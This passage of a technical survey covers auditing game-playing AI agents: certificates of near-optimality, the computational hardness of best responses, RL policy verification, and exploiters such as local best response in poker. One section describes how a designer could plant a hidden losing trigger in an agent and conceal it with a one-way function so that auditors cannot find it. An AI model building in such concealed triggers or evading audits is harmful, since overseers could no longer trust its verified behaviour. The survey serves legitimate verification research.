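The maximum is what a best response to $\sigma_2$ would earn if every cut branch turned out as well as possible for player 1, so it is at least the value of the game. The minimum is what the agent earns against a best-responding opponent if every cut branch turns out as badly as possible for the agent, so it is at most the agent's true guarantee. Each takes one best-response calculation on the trunk, so the check runs in time linear in the size of the trunk, however large the full game is. The auditor has to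 supply $\sigma_2$, and the bound is valid for any choice, though a poor one makes it loose.

The bound holds however the agent plays below the cuts, so an auditor checking a neural network never has to run it in those positions.

How much a cut can add to the gap depends on how likely play is to reach the branch. Suppose payoffs range from −1 to 1, and the agent's choices and chance together lead into a branch with probability 0.001 when the opponent steers towards it. The lower bound there is wrong by at most 2, so cutting the branch adds at most 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 to the gap. The amounts from several cuts add up only if one opponent strategy can reach all the branches. If a thousand such branches each follow a different opening move by the opponent, cutting them all still adds at most 0.002, because the opponent makes only one opening move. If they instead follow a thousand different deals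 of the cards, one opponent strategy may be able to reach them all, and the cuts can add up to 2, which leaves no guarantee.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that the trunk needs to include only the positions that play can reach when at most one player departs from the two strategies. No best response can reach the other positions, so even infinite payoff bounds there don't weaken the proof.

### When small certificates exist

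In a game without chance or hidden information, an auditor can prove what player 1's strategy guarantees by following one move at each of player 1's turns and every legal move at each of player 2's. If the players alternate for eight turns in total, with ten legal moves at each turn, this proof covers 10,000 of the 100 million final positions. The proof for player 2 also covers 10,000. In general, the number of nodes in the certificate is about the square root of the number in the full tree. Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs, achieves the same reduction if it tries the best moves first.

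Matrix games, in which each player makes a single choice without seeing the other's, also have certificates of roughly square-root size if the auditor tolerates some error. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed this in 2003 with a sampling argument. They draw pure strategies at random from an equilibrium strategy and play each draw equally often. With enough draws, the resulting strategy earns almost the same as the original against every possible reply. If each player has a million choices, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the tolerance is 0.1 per player, about 730 draws suffice. The trunk then contains 730 rows and 730 columns of the payoff matrix, or 0.15% of its cells. Tightening the tolerance to 0.01 takes a hundred times as many draws, and the trunk grows to about 14% of the matrix. Exact certificates can require the whole matrix, because in some games every equilibrium uses every choice.

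Zhang and Sandholm generalise the sampling argument to sequential games in which the players learn little during play. They measure learning by *D*, the largest number of different final decisions that a single pure strategy can lead to. For a player who learns nothing, *D* is 1. A tree with *N* nodes and no chance moves has a certificate of size about $\sqrt N\,(D^2/\varepsilon^2)\log N$. This is smaller than the tree only if *D* grows more slowly than the fourth root of *N*.

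### A guessing game that needs almost the whole tree

Perfect-information games and matrix games both have small certificates, but some games in between do not. Zhang and Sandholm show this with repeated matching pennies. In each of *T* rounds, player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails and player 2 guesses which, for a stake of 1/*T*. After each round, player 2 learns what player 1 chose, but player 1 does not learn the guess. The tree has $N = 4^T$ leaves.

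If player 1 favours heads after some sequence of earlier choices, player 2 will guess heads whenever that sequence occurs. A near-optimal player 1 must therefore choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability in almost every round, which spreads its play over nearly all of the $2^T$ possible sequences. If the auditor cuts most of the positions at some depth and player 2 guesses at random, play will probably reach a cut with several rounds left. The bound that favours player 2 counts all of those rounds as wins for player 2. Unless the cuts are very close to the end of the game, these extra wins widen the gap by more than the tolerance.

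A certificate with tolerance ε therefore needs on the order of $N^{1-O(\varepsilon)}$ nodes, and the constants in the proof give an exponent of $1-16\varepsilon$. For 20 rounds and a tolerance of 0.01, the certificate needs at least three billion of the 1.1 trillion leaves, whereas the square root of the number of leaves is about a million. The difficulty comes from what player 2 learns between rounds. If player 2 learned nothing until the end, the game would amount to one large matrix game and would have a small certificate.

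### Finding a certificate

Even when a small certificate exists, finding it can be hard. Zhang and Sandholm prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation to the smallest certificate better than a factor proportional to log *N*, even with the whole tree as input. They reduce from set cover, the problem of choosing the fewest sets from a list of *m* that together contain every element. In the resulting game, player 2 can leave immediately, in which case player 1 receives 1/(2*m*). If player 2 stays, player 1 picks a set and player 2, without seeing it, picks an element. Player 1 receives 1 if the set contains the element and 0 otherwise.

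To prove that player 2 should leave, a certificate has to show that player 1 would earn at least 1/(2*m*) if player 2 stayed. If the trunk includes *k* sets that cover every element, player 1 can choose among them at random and earn at least 1/*k*, which is enough. If the sets in the trunk miss an element, player 2 can pick that element, and the trunk no longer proves that player 1 earns anything. Padding moves make each set increase the trunk's size by the same amount, so a smaller certificate means a smaller cover.

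This result has limited importance for an auditor. Someone who has the whole tree can audit a strategy directly, and Zhang and Sandholm remark that in practice any certificate of reasonable size will do. An auditor who can explore the game only by querying a program about one position at a time faces a more serious obstacle. For example, in one game player 1 enters a string of *n* bits and wins if it matches a secret code, and player 2 decides who wins after a wrong code. The certificate is the path to the right code, with about *n* nodes. But an auditor who doesn't know the code may have to try a constant fraction of all $2^n$ strings, so for *n* = 50 a proof of about 50 steps can take around 10^15 steps to find. This lower bound doesn't depend on whether P equals NP.

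For zero-sum games, Zhang and Sandholm nevertheless give a search algorithm that often stops early. It starts with a trunk that contains only the root and repeats the following steps:

1. Solve the trunk twice, once with every cut branch paying its lower bound and once with every cut branch paying its upper bound.
2. Take player 1's strategy from the lower-bound solution and player 2's from the upper-bound solution. These are the cautious strategies, and the difference between the two solutions' values bounds the sum of their exploitabilities.
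3. Take the other two strategies, in which each player is optimistic about the cut branches, and expand every cut branch that they reach when played against each other. If there are none, stop.

When the algorithm stops in step 3, the cautious strategies are an exact equilibrium of the full game. An auditor who accepts an error of ε can stop as soon as the difference in step 2 falls below ε. If the auditor has to estimate the chance probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds only with high probability, but the number of samples depends on the trunk, not the full game.

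Other algorithms can also take a very long time to find a simple equilibrium. Double oracle keeps a short list of strategies for each player, solves the game restricted to those lists, adds a best response for each player, and repeats. In practice it often needs only tens or hundreds of rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) describes a game in which two players each choose a *k*-bit number, one bit at a time. The larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly one. In equilibrium, both players choose the largest possible number. But the best response to a list of numbers is at most one more than the largest number on it, so from a random start the algorithm takes on the order of $2^k$ rounds.

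### How large certificates are in practice

Zhang and Sandholm ran their search on several small games and found an exact certificate every time. In *k*-rank Goofspiel, each player holds the numbers 1 to *k* and uses each once to bid for a series of prizes. The players learn who won each prize but not what their opponent bid. In the perfect-information variant, the second player sees the first player's bid before bidding.

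| Game | Nodes in the game | Certificate found | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-rank Goofspiel, perfect information | 2,006,323 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| 6-rank Goofspiel | 2,006,323 | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| 5-rank Goofspiel, prizes in random order | 8,530,656 | 21.7% | 16.3% |
| 13-rank limit Leduc poker | 3,578,472 | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Trimming removes the positions that play can reach only if both players depart from their strategies. Hiding the bids makes the certificate twelve times larger in a game with the same number of nodes. A random prize order also tends to enlarge certificates, because a strategy must then cover every order the prizes might appear in.

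The Leduc game in these experiments has no limit on raises, so its tree is infinite. The table counts only the part with at most 12 consecutive raises, and the algorithm never expanded a position beyond that part. It therefore solved an infinite game exactly, by proving that neither player gains from raising further.

The certificate takes up a smaller share of the tree as the games grow. In ordinary Goofspiel, it falls from 27.5% of the tree with four ranks to 13.3% with six. But the number of nodes in the certificate still rises steeply, roughly as the size of the tree to the power of 0.85, and Leduc follows a similar pattern. If the same were true of no-limit Texas hold'em, which has 10^160 decision points, its certificate would have more than 10^130 nodes.

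### Certifying an agent that somebody else trained

In these experiments, the algorithm also chose the strategies, which an auditor cannot do. It solves each trunk by linear programming, which gives many actions a probability of exactly zero, and those zeros make cuts free. Zhang and Sandholm note that iterative solvers such as CFR typically give every action some probability. Neural networks usually do the same, because their final layer turns any set of scores into positive probabilities. No branch is then exactly irrelevant, so free cuts remove nothing from the tree.

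If payoffs are bounded, the auditor can also cut branches that the agent plays with small probability, without adding much to the gap. Suppose an agent makes at most 20 decisions per game and chooses its most likely action 99.9% of the time at each one. Whatever the opponent does, the agent plays only its most likely actions in at least 98% of games. If the highest and lowest payoffs differ by 2, cutting every branch that begins with another action adds at most 0.04 to the gap. This doesn't work for an agent that has to bluff or guess, because it gives several actions substantial probability at many of its decisions.

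Another option is to remove the rare actions from the agent itself. Obscuro, a program that Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, does this at Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Before each move, it discards all but the one to three most probable actions. The designers added this trimming to improve the program's play, and it did, but it also makes a strategy sparser. Obscuro plays at a superhuman level but has no certificate, because it saves time by ignoring positions that could in theory matter. An auditor who certifies a trimmed strategy must also check that the agent plays the trimmed version.

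Zhang and Sandholm left open whether there is an easy way to construct the smallest trunk that proves a given strategy near-optimal. An auditor can still grow a trunk around a fixed agent by repeatedly computing the opponent's best response, under the bounds that favour the opponent, and expanding the cut branches that response enters. Each round gives a valid bound on the agent's guarantee, but the trunk may become too large to handle before the bound becomes useful.

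Certificates published in 2026 avoid the problem by using information that an outside auditor may not have. *When Are We Near Nash?* (Li and Huang, 2026) bounds the gap without computing a best response. It uses the solver's running totals of regret, which record how much each player would have gained by playing differently during training. In three sets of 64 non-zero-sum Leduc variants, solvers brought the gap below 0.00001 in 173 games, and the certificate proved this in 172 of them. The certificate applies only to the average strategy of a solver that keeps such totals, and each check takes time proportional to the number of leaves in the full game. For any other strategy, the auditor must still compute a best response for each player.

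Another certificate covers changes to a strategy. Strong poker programs compute a rough "blueprint" for the whole game in advance and refine it during play, in the part of the tree they have reached. Li and Huang (2026), in *Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games*, bound how much such a refinement can increase the largest gain available to any one player. The bound has four terms:

- the payoff that the blueprint left unclaimed in that part of the tree,
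- the error in the refinement,
- what the opponents can gain there by best-responding, and
- any change in the players' total payoff, which is zero in poker without a house fee.

Computing the bound requires best responses only inside the refined part of the tree. In three-player Leduc, unchecked refinement raised the gap beyond a small tolerance in 12% of cases. Keeping the blueprint whenever the bound exceeded the tolerance prevented all of these increases and still accepted 86% of the updates from the standard refinement method. In a six-player game, the check took 27 seconds, compared with 170 minutes for the refinement. The bound is relative to the blueprint, so an auditor who doesn't know the blueprint's gap learns only that the refined strategy's gap is not much larger.

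The hedged poker strategies in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* also come with exact certificates, but these require a best-response calculation over the whole tree. Li and Huang leave a sound approximate version for full-scale poker to future work.

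## When the best response itself is hard to compute

Working from the leaves to the root takes linear time only if the responder forgets nothing and the auditor has the whole game tree, including the agent's probability for every action. Audits of trained agents often don't meet one of these conditions. The opponents may be a team whose members cannot communicate, or the auditor may have only the rules of the game and the agent's neural network. Finding the best response is then harder, and in some cases provably no polynomial-time algorithm can do it.

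### Players that forget

Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff, even with the whole game tree as input. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, show that the problem stays NP-hard when the player faces only chance. One of their proofs reduces from 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies all of *m* clauses. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", as in "*x* or not *y* or *z*".

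In the corresponding game, chance picks one of the *m* clauses with equal probability. The player sets that clause's three variables one at a time, and receives 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. The tree has only 8*m* leaves. Each variable has a single information set, so a player who is about to set *x* knows neither the clause nor its own earlier settings. It must set *x* the same way in every clause, so a pure strategy is an assignment to all the variables. The expected payoff is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies, so the player can achieve an expected payoff of 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

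The best response in the same game is also hard to approximate closely. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the player earns at most 1 − 1/*m*. An FPTAS with error below 1/(2*m*) would therefore distinguish satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas in polynomial time, so none exists unless P equals NP. A rough approximation is easy, because setting every variable by a coin toss satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. A 1997 theorem by Johan Håstad implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction above 7/8, even when all clauses can be satisfied, unless P equals NP.

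Some players forget that they have already been in an information set. In the absentminded driver game, a driver earns 1 for taking the second of two exits and 0 otherwise, but cannot remember at an exit whether it is the first. Always exiting and never exiting both earn 0. Exiting with probability *p* earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Such a player may have to randomise to play a best response, which is never necessary under perfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues also show that maximising any polynomial over a set of probabilities amounts to solving a game of this kind, and that the optimal probabilities can be irrational.

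A best response can be hard to compute when the opponents are a team whose members cannot share what they see. *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2025) treats such a team as one player with imperfect recall and gives an example based on graph colouring. In a version adapted to auditing, the agent picks two vertices at random, possibly the same one twice, and shows one to each of two opponents. Each opponent names one of three colours without hearing the other. They win if they name the same colour for the same vertex and different colours for vertices that share an edge. They can win every time exactly when the graph has a valid three-colouring, and deciding whether it does is NP-complete.

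The auditor can avoid the difficulty by assuming that the team members pool their information. This restores perfect recall and can only help the team, so the linear-time algorithm gives an upper limit on the damage. That limit may be far too high. If the agent shows one opponent a random ten-bit number and the other has to repeat it, the opponents always win when they pool their information, but otherwise they win only one game in 1,024 on average. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) studies the ratio between the payoffs with and without perfect recall. This ratio can be arbitrarily large, and the paper proves that it is NP-hard to compute or approximate.

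When the agent forgets, it becomes hard to compute the benchmark, which is the best guarantee available to a player with the same limited memory. Berker and colleagues note that many strong poker programs discard some of what they have seen to save space. An auditor can still compute such a program's guaranteed payoff in linear time, because only the responder's memory matters for a best response. Tewolde and colleagues expect other AI agents to have this limitation too. For example, a driving assistant may be forbidden to store data about the driver, and copies of one agent on many phones may have to act without contacting each other.

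The benchmark is also hard to compute if the overseer insists on a deterministic agent, perhaps because deterministic behaviour is easier to verify. Li and colleagues prove this with a game in which chance draws a whole number from a list and the player keeps or discards it. The opponent sees neither the number nor the choice, and bets on whether the numbers the player would keep add up to more or less than a target *k*. If their sum is *S*, the player's average payoff is *S* against one bet and 2*k* − *S* against the other. A deterministic player can guarantee *k* only if some of the numbers in the list add up to exactly *k*, and deciding whether any do is NP-complete. A player who may randomise can keep each number with a suitable probability, and a computer can find its best strategy in polynomial time.

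### Rules instead of a tree

For a large game, the auditor usually has one program that applies the rules and another that plays as the agent. Suppose both programs are fast and deterministic, the game has no chance moves, and its length is polynomial in the size of the input. Deciding whether any line of play beats the agent is then in NP, because anyone can check a winning list of the opponent's moves by replaying the game. This holds even if some information is hidden from the opponent because, as Li and colleagues explain, an opponent who knows a deterministic agent's strategy can work out the whole game in advance.

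The problem is also NP-hard, even in a trivial game. The opponent makes *n* binary moves, and the agent then either claims victory or resigns. The agent is a small neural network built from a 3SAT formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses. Let $s_j$ be the number of terms in clause *j* that the opponent's moves make true. The network computes

$$h_j=\max(0,\,1-s_j),\qquad r=\max\Big(0,\ 1-\sum_{j=1}^m h_j\Big),$$

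and the agent resigns if $r=1$. Each $h_j$ is 1 if the moves leave clause *j* unsatisfied and 0 otherwise, so $r$ is 1 exactly when the moves satisfy the whole formula. The agent is beatable if and only if the formula is satisfiable. For a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, the network needs only 4,001 of these units.

Finding a winning line against a deterministic agent is therefore NP-complete, and confirming that there is none is coNP-complete.

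Randomness makes the problem harder because the opponent can react to it. Suppose that in each of *n* rounds the agent tosses a coin publicly and the opponent has to name the result. An opponent who fixes all its moves in advance wins all *n* rounds with probability $1/2^n$, while one who waits for each toss is certain to win them all. This winning strategy is easy to describe, but in general a strategy must specify a move after every sequence of tosses and may have no description shorter than the full list. An auditor therefore cannot count on a short proof that the agent is beatable.

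If the opponent sees everything, a computer can still find the best response with a polynomial amount of memory. It explores one branch at a time, averages over the random outcomes, takes the maximum over the opponent's moves, and stores only the current path. This puts the problem in PSPACE. The problem is also PSPACE-hard. Suppose the agent chooses all its moves by tossing coins. An opponent can be certain of winning only if it has a winning reply to every sequence of tosses, and it would then also beat a player who chose those moves deliberately. The check of the unbeatable Dark Hex strategy relied on the same fact. Deciding whether one player can force a win in a game with short rules is a standard PSPACE-complete problem, so auditing an agent that plays at random can be as hard as solving a game against a perfect adversary.

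In *Games against nature* (1985), Papadimitriou used this connection to give a new characterisation of PSPACE in terms of games against a disinterested opponent who moves at random. A trained agent with fixed action probabilities is such an opponent. Chance moves in the rules have the same effect, even if the agent is deterministic.

If the opponents are also a team that cannot communicate, auditing is harder still. Li and colleagues describe logical formulas in which each variable may depend on only some of the earlier ones, just as a team member can react only to what it has seen. Deciding whether such a formula is true is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Using a coin-tossing agent, as before, we can turn these formulas into audits. NEXP is strictly larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve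 all of these audits, even if P equals NP.

### Hidden state

A Markov decision process falls between a full tree and a rulebook. It lists the possible states of a system and the probability of moving from one to another after each action. Once the auditor fixes the agent's strategy, the opponent often faces a problem of this kind. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that if the decision-maker sees the current state, an algorithm can find its best strategy in polynomial time. This problem is P-complete, so using many processors at once probably would not speed it up much. They also showed that if the decision-maker sees the state only in part, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

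This is consistent with the linear-time algorithm for games with hidden cards, because that algorithm takes the whole game tree as input, which can be far larger than a list of states. A responder who cannot see the state has to act on everything it has observed so far, and the tree has a separate information set for each such history. A game with ten states and two possible observations per step has a short list of states, but after 40 steps it has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, histories.

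The auditor might instead look only for opponents with a short description, such as a small program. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that this restriction lowers the difficulty but does not remove it.

| What the decision-maker sees | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | Find the best strategy | P-complete |
| Part of the state | Find the best strategy | PSPACE-complete |
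| Part of the state | Calculate the expected payoff of a small strategy | PP-complete |
| Part of the state | Find the best small strategy | NP^PP-complete |

PP is the class of questions about whether more than half of a program's random runs succeed, and it lies between NP and PSPACE. NP^PP covers problems that a computer could solve by guessing a short answer and checking it using a PP solver. Even calculating exactly how much a small opponent program wins can therefore be hard, but an auditor can still estimate its average winnings by playing many games.

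Accepting a near-optimal answer often doesn't help either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* finds that for several variants of the hidden-state problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a strategy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the optimum. Depending on the variant, the result is either unconditional or assumes that P differs from NP, PSPACE or EXP (the problems solvable in exponential time). *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* notes that when the model has a compressed description, finding the optimal strategy in polynomial time is provably impossible.

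### Finding one losing line by trial

An auditor who can only play against the agent may have to search blindly, as in the earlier secret-code game, and this is slow whether or not P equals NP. Suppose that the opponent makes *n* binary moves and that the agent errs only after one particular sequence of them. After every other sequence it plays correctly and gives no hint. If the fatal sequence is equally likely to be any of the $2^n$ possibilities, each unsuccessful trial rules out one sequence and reveals nothing about the rest. Adapting later trials to earlier results therefore gains nothing, and *k* distinct trials find the error with probability

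$$\frac{k}{2^n}.$$

If the sequence is fixed but unknown, an auditor who picks *k* distinct trials at random has the same chance of finding it, and no method can guarantee a better chance against every possible sequence.

| Distinct trials | Chance of finding the error, *n* = 20 | Chance of finding the error, *n* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 1 million | 95% | 1 in 1.1 million |
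| 1 billion | Certain after 1,048,576 trials | 0.09% |

At a thousand games per second, trying every sequence takes about 17 minutes for *n* = 20 and 35 years for *n* = 40. An auditor who picks moves at random without keeping a record does worse, because they may repeat sequences. For *n* = 20, this auditor has about a 61% chance of finding the error in a million games. An opponent trained against the agent faces the same limit if it too learns only from the results of games.

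Against random play, the agent with *n* = 40 errs about once in 1.1 trillion games, so its match results would look perfect. But an opponent who knows the sequence can trigger the error in every game.

This formula does not limit an auditor who can read the network. If one unit's weights encode the fatal sequence, inspecting them may reveal it immediately. The auditor can also run the relevant part of the network without playing full games. At a billion checks per second, checking all the sequences takes 18 minutes for *n* = 40, but would still take about 10^22 years for *n* = 128.

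Reading the network does not remove the worst-case difficulty, because finding the losing moves in the 3SAT network is NP-hard even with every weight visible. A designer could also hide the losing sequence with a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The agent would apply the function to the opponent's moves and err if the result matched a stored value. An auditor could see the function and the stored value but would have no practical way to work out the moves. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though much of modern cryptography assumes they do. The auditor might still notice the unexplained check and reject the agent because of it.

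### Opponents with limited computing power

Some simple agents are easy to audit even in games that never end. One kind plays the same small game repeatedly and has a finite number of internal states, which determine its moves. Tit-for-tat, for example, starts the repeated prisoner's dilemma by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Against tit-for-tat, an opponent averages 3 by always cooperating, 2.5 by alternating, and close to 1 by always defecting. In general, the best long-run response is to steer the agent into the cycle of states with the highest average payoff for the opponent, and a computer can find that cycle in polynomial time.

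This works because the opponent can keep track of the agent's state. If the agent is drawn at random from a list of such machines and the opponent doesn't know which one it faces, the problem becomes NP-hard. To encode a 3SAT formula with *n* variables, let machine *j* make the same fixed moves as all the others for *n* rounds, while recording whether the opponent's moves satisfy clause *j*. After that, it cooperates forever if they do and defects forever if they don't. The opponent's best response is to play an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. Finding one is hard even though each machine needs only about 2*n* states for the first *n* rounds.

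When agents have unlimited memory, the problem can be impossible for any algorithm to solve. An agent might simulate another program one step per round, defecting until that program halts and cooperating afterwards. The opponent's highest long-run payoff then depends on whether the program ever halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

These results all measure the agent against an opponent with unlimited computing time. In *Computational Extensive-Form Games*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) define equilibrium for players who can run only polynomial-time programs. In their example, player 1 seals one of two options in an envelope, player 2 names an option, and player 1 then opens or destroys the envelope. Player 1 wins 1 by revealing a different option from the one player 2 named, and otherwise loses 1. Player 1 can guarantee an average payoff of 0 by choosing at random.

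Players without envelopes can use a commitment scheme, a cryptographic method in which player 1 sends a coded message that fixes the choice without revealing it. A player 2 with unlimited time can decode the message and always win. Every strategy for player 1 therefore guarantees only −1, so the value of the game is −1 and an exact audit gives every strategy an exploitability of zero. A player who chooses at random and one who always commits to the same option get the same score, although the first breaks even against any realistic opponent and the second loses every game to an opponent who knows its habit.

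Halpern and colleagues' definition separates the two by considering only deviations that a polynomial-time program can carry out. They cannot require exact best responses, because there may be none. For every program that tries to break the code, another may do slightly better by running a little longer. They therefore require only that no deviation gains a player more than a negligible amount, meaning one that eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant *c* as the message length *n* grows. They prove that every equilibrium of the envelope game, or of any other game that such a scheme properly implements, has a counterpart among polynomial-time players.

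An overseer who adopts this standard requires safety only against feasible opponents. An agent with one randomly placed fatal sequence could pass, because polynomially many trials find the sequence with negligible probability. But whoever planted the sequence doesn't have to search for it. The definition also describes only what happens as *n* grows, so the overseer can't use it to determine whether an agent is safe at a particular length, such as 40 moves.

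### Verifying a fixed policy

In reinforcement learning, a strategy is called a policy, and researchers verify policies against requirements such as never hitting an obstacle. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) starts with single decisions, such as whether expected sensor noise could make a robot drive forward when an obstacle is ahead. Even this check is NP-hard for neural networks. Finding every input that leads to an unsafe action is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem.

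Many practical tools check a whole range of inputs at once by calculating, layer by layer, a range that must contain all the resulting outputs. If the output range excludes the unsafe action, the policy is safe for every input in the range it checked. Otherwise, the tool splits the input range and repeats the calculation on each part, which may take exponentially many splits in the worst case.

The time needed to audit actual policies can depend heavily on the precision required. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the unsafe inputs. An approximate method called PREMAP mapped 90.8% of them in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling-based method mapped 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%. The faster methods show where most failures lie, which helps with retraining, but they could miss a fatal input. The networks in these comparisons were fairly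 simple, with no memory of earlier observations.

A policy can be unsafe even when each decision is safe on its own, because small errors can add up over many steps. Verifying a whole sequence of decisions requires a model of how the environment responds, and the number of situations to consider grows quickly with the number of steps. Marzari and colleagues report that there are no standard benchmarks for this problem. Networks with memory are harder still to audit, because the auditor has to work out which internal states real histories can produce. A tool that includes other states may report failures that could never happen.

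The auditor may also not know the environment exactly. In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) study Markov decision processes in which each reward and transition probability is known only to lie within an interval. They call a policy safe if, in every model that fits the intervals, its expected reward is within a set margin of the best achievable in that model. They prove that deciding whether a fixed policy is safe is coNP-hard, even if the rewards are known exactly and the policy assigns one action to each state. Their proof encodes a graph in the uncertain probabilities, so that the policy is unsafe exactly when the graph's vertices can be split into two groups with enough edges between them.

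Checking a fixed target, such as an expected reward of at least 10 in every model, is much easier than checking a limit on the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best alternative. For a fixed target, the auditor can assume the worst probabilities for the policy at each state and compute its lowest possible reward. This doesn't work for the gap, because a change in probabilities that lowers the policy's reward may lower the best alternative's just as much. Checking only the extreme probabilities can also miss the largest gap. In one three-state example, the gap reaches about 1.63 at intermediate probabilities but only 1.43 at the extremes, so an auditor who checked only the extremes would wrongly approve the policy for a limit of 1.5.

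*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) had earlier shown a related problem to be hard for a similar reason. Given a new policy and an existing one, it is NP-hard to find the model in which the new policy does worst relative to the existing one. The problem takes polynomial time if the auditor knows exactly how the environment responds to the existing policy, because that policy's reward is then the same in every model.

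Song and Marrero prove upper bounds on the gap to avoid the exact calculation. The simplest bound subtracts the policy's lowest reward in any model from the highest optimal reward in any model. This bound is always valid, but it can combine two models that could not both be true. If every state offers only one action, every policy is optimal, yet the bound can still be positive. Tighter bounds compare actions within the same model. In a case study of blood-pressure treatment, a method of this kind certified more than one treatment option for 93.6% of about 32 million US adults who had several admissible treatments, with a maximum expected loss of 0.03 years of healthy life.

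## Audits by search and trained opponents

An auditor who cannot search a whole game can still look for one opponent that beats the agent. The auditor can build this opponent, called an exploiter, with a short search before each move, reinforcement learning, or both. Researchers have used exploiters to uncover large weaknesses in a Go program far stronger than any human and in poker programs that did well in competitions. A winning exploiter proves that the agent has a weakness, but a loss is inconclusive because the exploiter may be poor.

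### What an exploiter can prove

Let player 1 be the agent again, and let $\hat\sigma_2$ be the exploiter's strategy. The agent's guaranteed payoff cannot exceed its payoff against this one opponent, so

$$e(\sigma_1)\ \ge\ v-u_1(\sigma_1,\hat\sigma_2).$$

The auditor can estimate $u_1(\sigma_1,\hat\sigma_2)$ by playing many games, and the bound holds no matter how the auditor found the exploiter. If each player takes each seat equally often, the value $v$ cancels, and the exploiter's average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability averaged over the two seats.

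In a game that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an exploiter that wins a share *w* of its games earns 2*w* − 1 per game on average. A win rate of 97% therefore proves an exploitability of at least 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. A win rate below 50% does not prove that the agent is exploitable, because even a copy of the agent would win half the time.

A failed attack is evidence of safety only if the auditor has a guarantee about the exploiter. If the exploiter's winnings are guaranteed to be within δ of a best response's, the agent's exploitability is at most those winnings plus δ. A search of the full tree gives δ = 0, but no method in this section gives a useful δ for a large game. For example, if only one sequence of 40 binary moves beats the agent, an exploiter that learns only from the results of games will almost certainly miss it.

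### Looking one action ahead in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, a simple method for exploiting agents in no-limit Texas hold'em. It needs the agent's action probabilities for every hand the agent might hold. At the start of a game, it treats all possible hands as equally likely. Each time the agent acts, it multiplies each hand's probability by the probability that the agent would take that action with it, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the exact probability that the agent holds each hand.

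The exploiter then compares its own actions, assuming that the agent either folds immediately or that both players check and call until the end. Let *P* be the chips in the pot, *c* the cost of calling, and *w* the exploiter's chance of winning if it calls. If it raises by *a*, let *f* be the chance that the agent folds and *w*′ the exploiter's chance of winning if the agent stays in. Folding is worth zero, and the other actions are worth

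$$U(\text{call})=wP-(1-w)c,$$

$$U(\text{raise } a)=fP+(1-f)\big[w'(P+a)-(1-w')(c+a)\big].$$

Suppose the pot holds two chips, the exploiter faces no bet, and it has a 40% chance of winning. Checking is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 chips. If a two-chip bet makes the agent fold half the time, and the exploiter has a 30% chance against the hands that call, betting is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2) = 0.9 chips. The exploiter therefore bets, although it will probably lose if the agent calls.

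The exploiter queries the agent about each of the 1,326 possible hands after every bet it considers, so with *n* possible bet sizes, a game against it takes up to 1,326*n* + 1 times as long as an ordinary game. Some programs compute their play for all hands at once, which reduces the factor to about *n* + 1.

Lisý and Bowling tested several programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. That year's top three programs beat one another by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per game. In its best configuration, local best response beat every competition program they tested by more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per game, over four times the 750 that a program loses by always folding.

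| Bets the exploiter may make | Betting rounds in which it may make them | Slumbot's loss | Act1's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | All | 522 | 407 |
| Pot-sized or all-in | Last two | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 sizes | All | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Local best response usually won far more when it had to check or call in the first two rounds, because it is greedy and otherwise bets heavily too soon. Against a program that always calls, the best response is to wait for the last card and then bet everything if the chance of winning exceeds one half, which earns about 50 big blinds per game. Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half, and earns 34. If it has to wait until the third round to bet, it earns 49.

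The exploiter's settings also changed which program looked safer. With 56 bet sizes in every round, Slumbot appeared to be about a third as exploitable as Act1. With the same bets in only the last two rounds, Act1 appeared slightly less exploitable.

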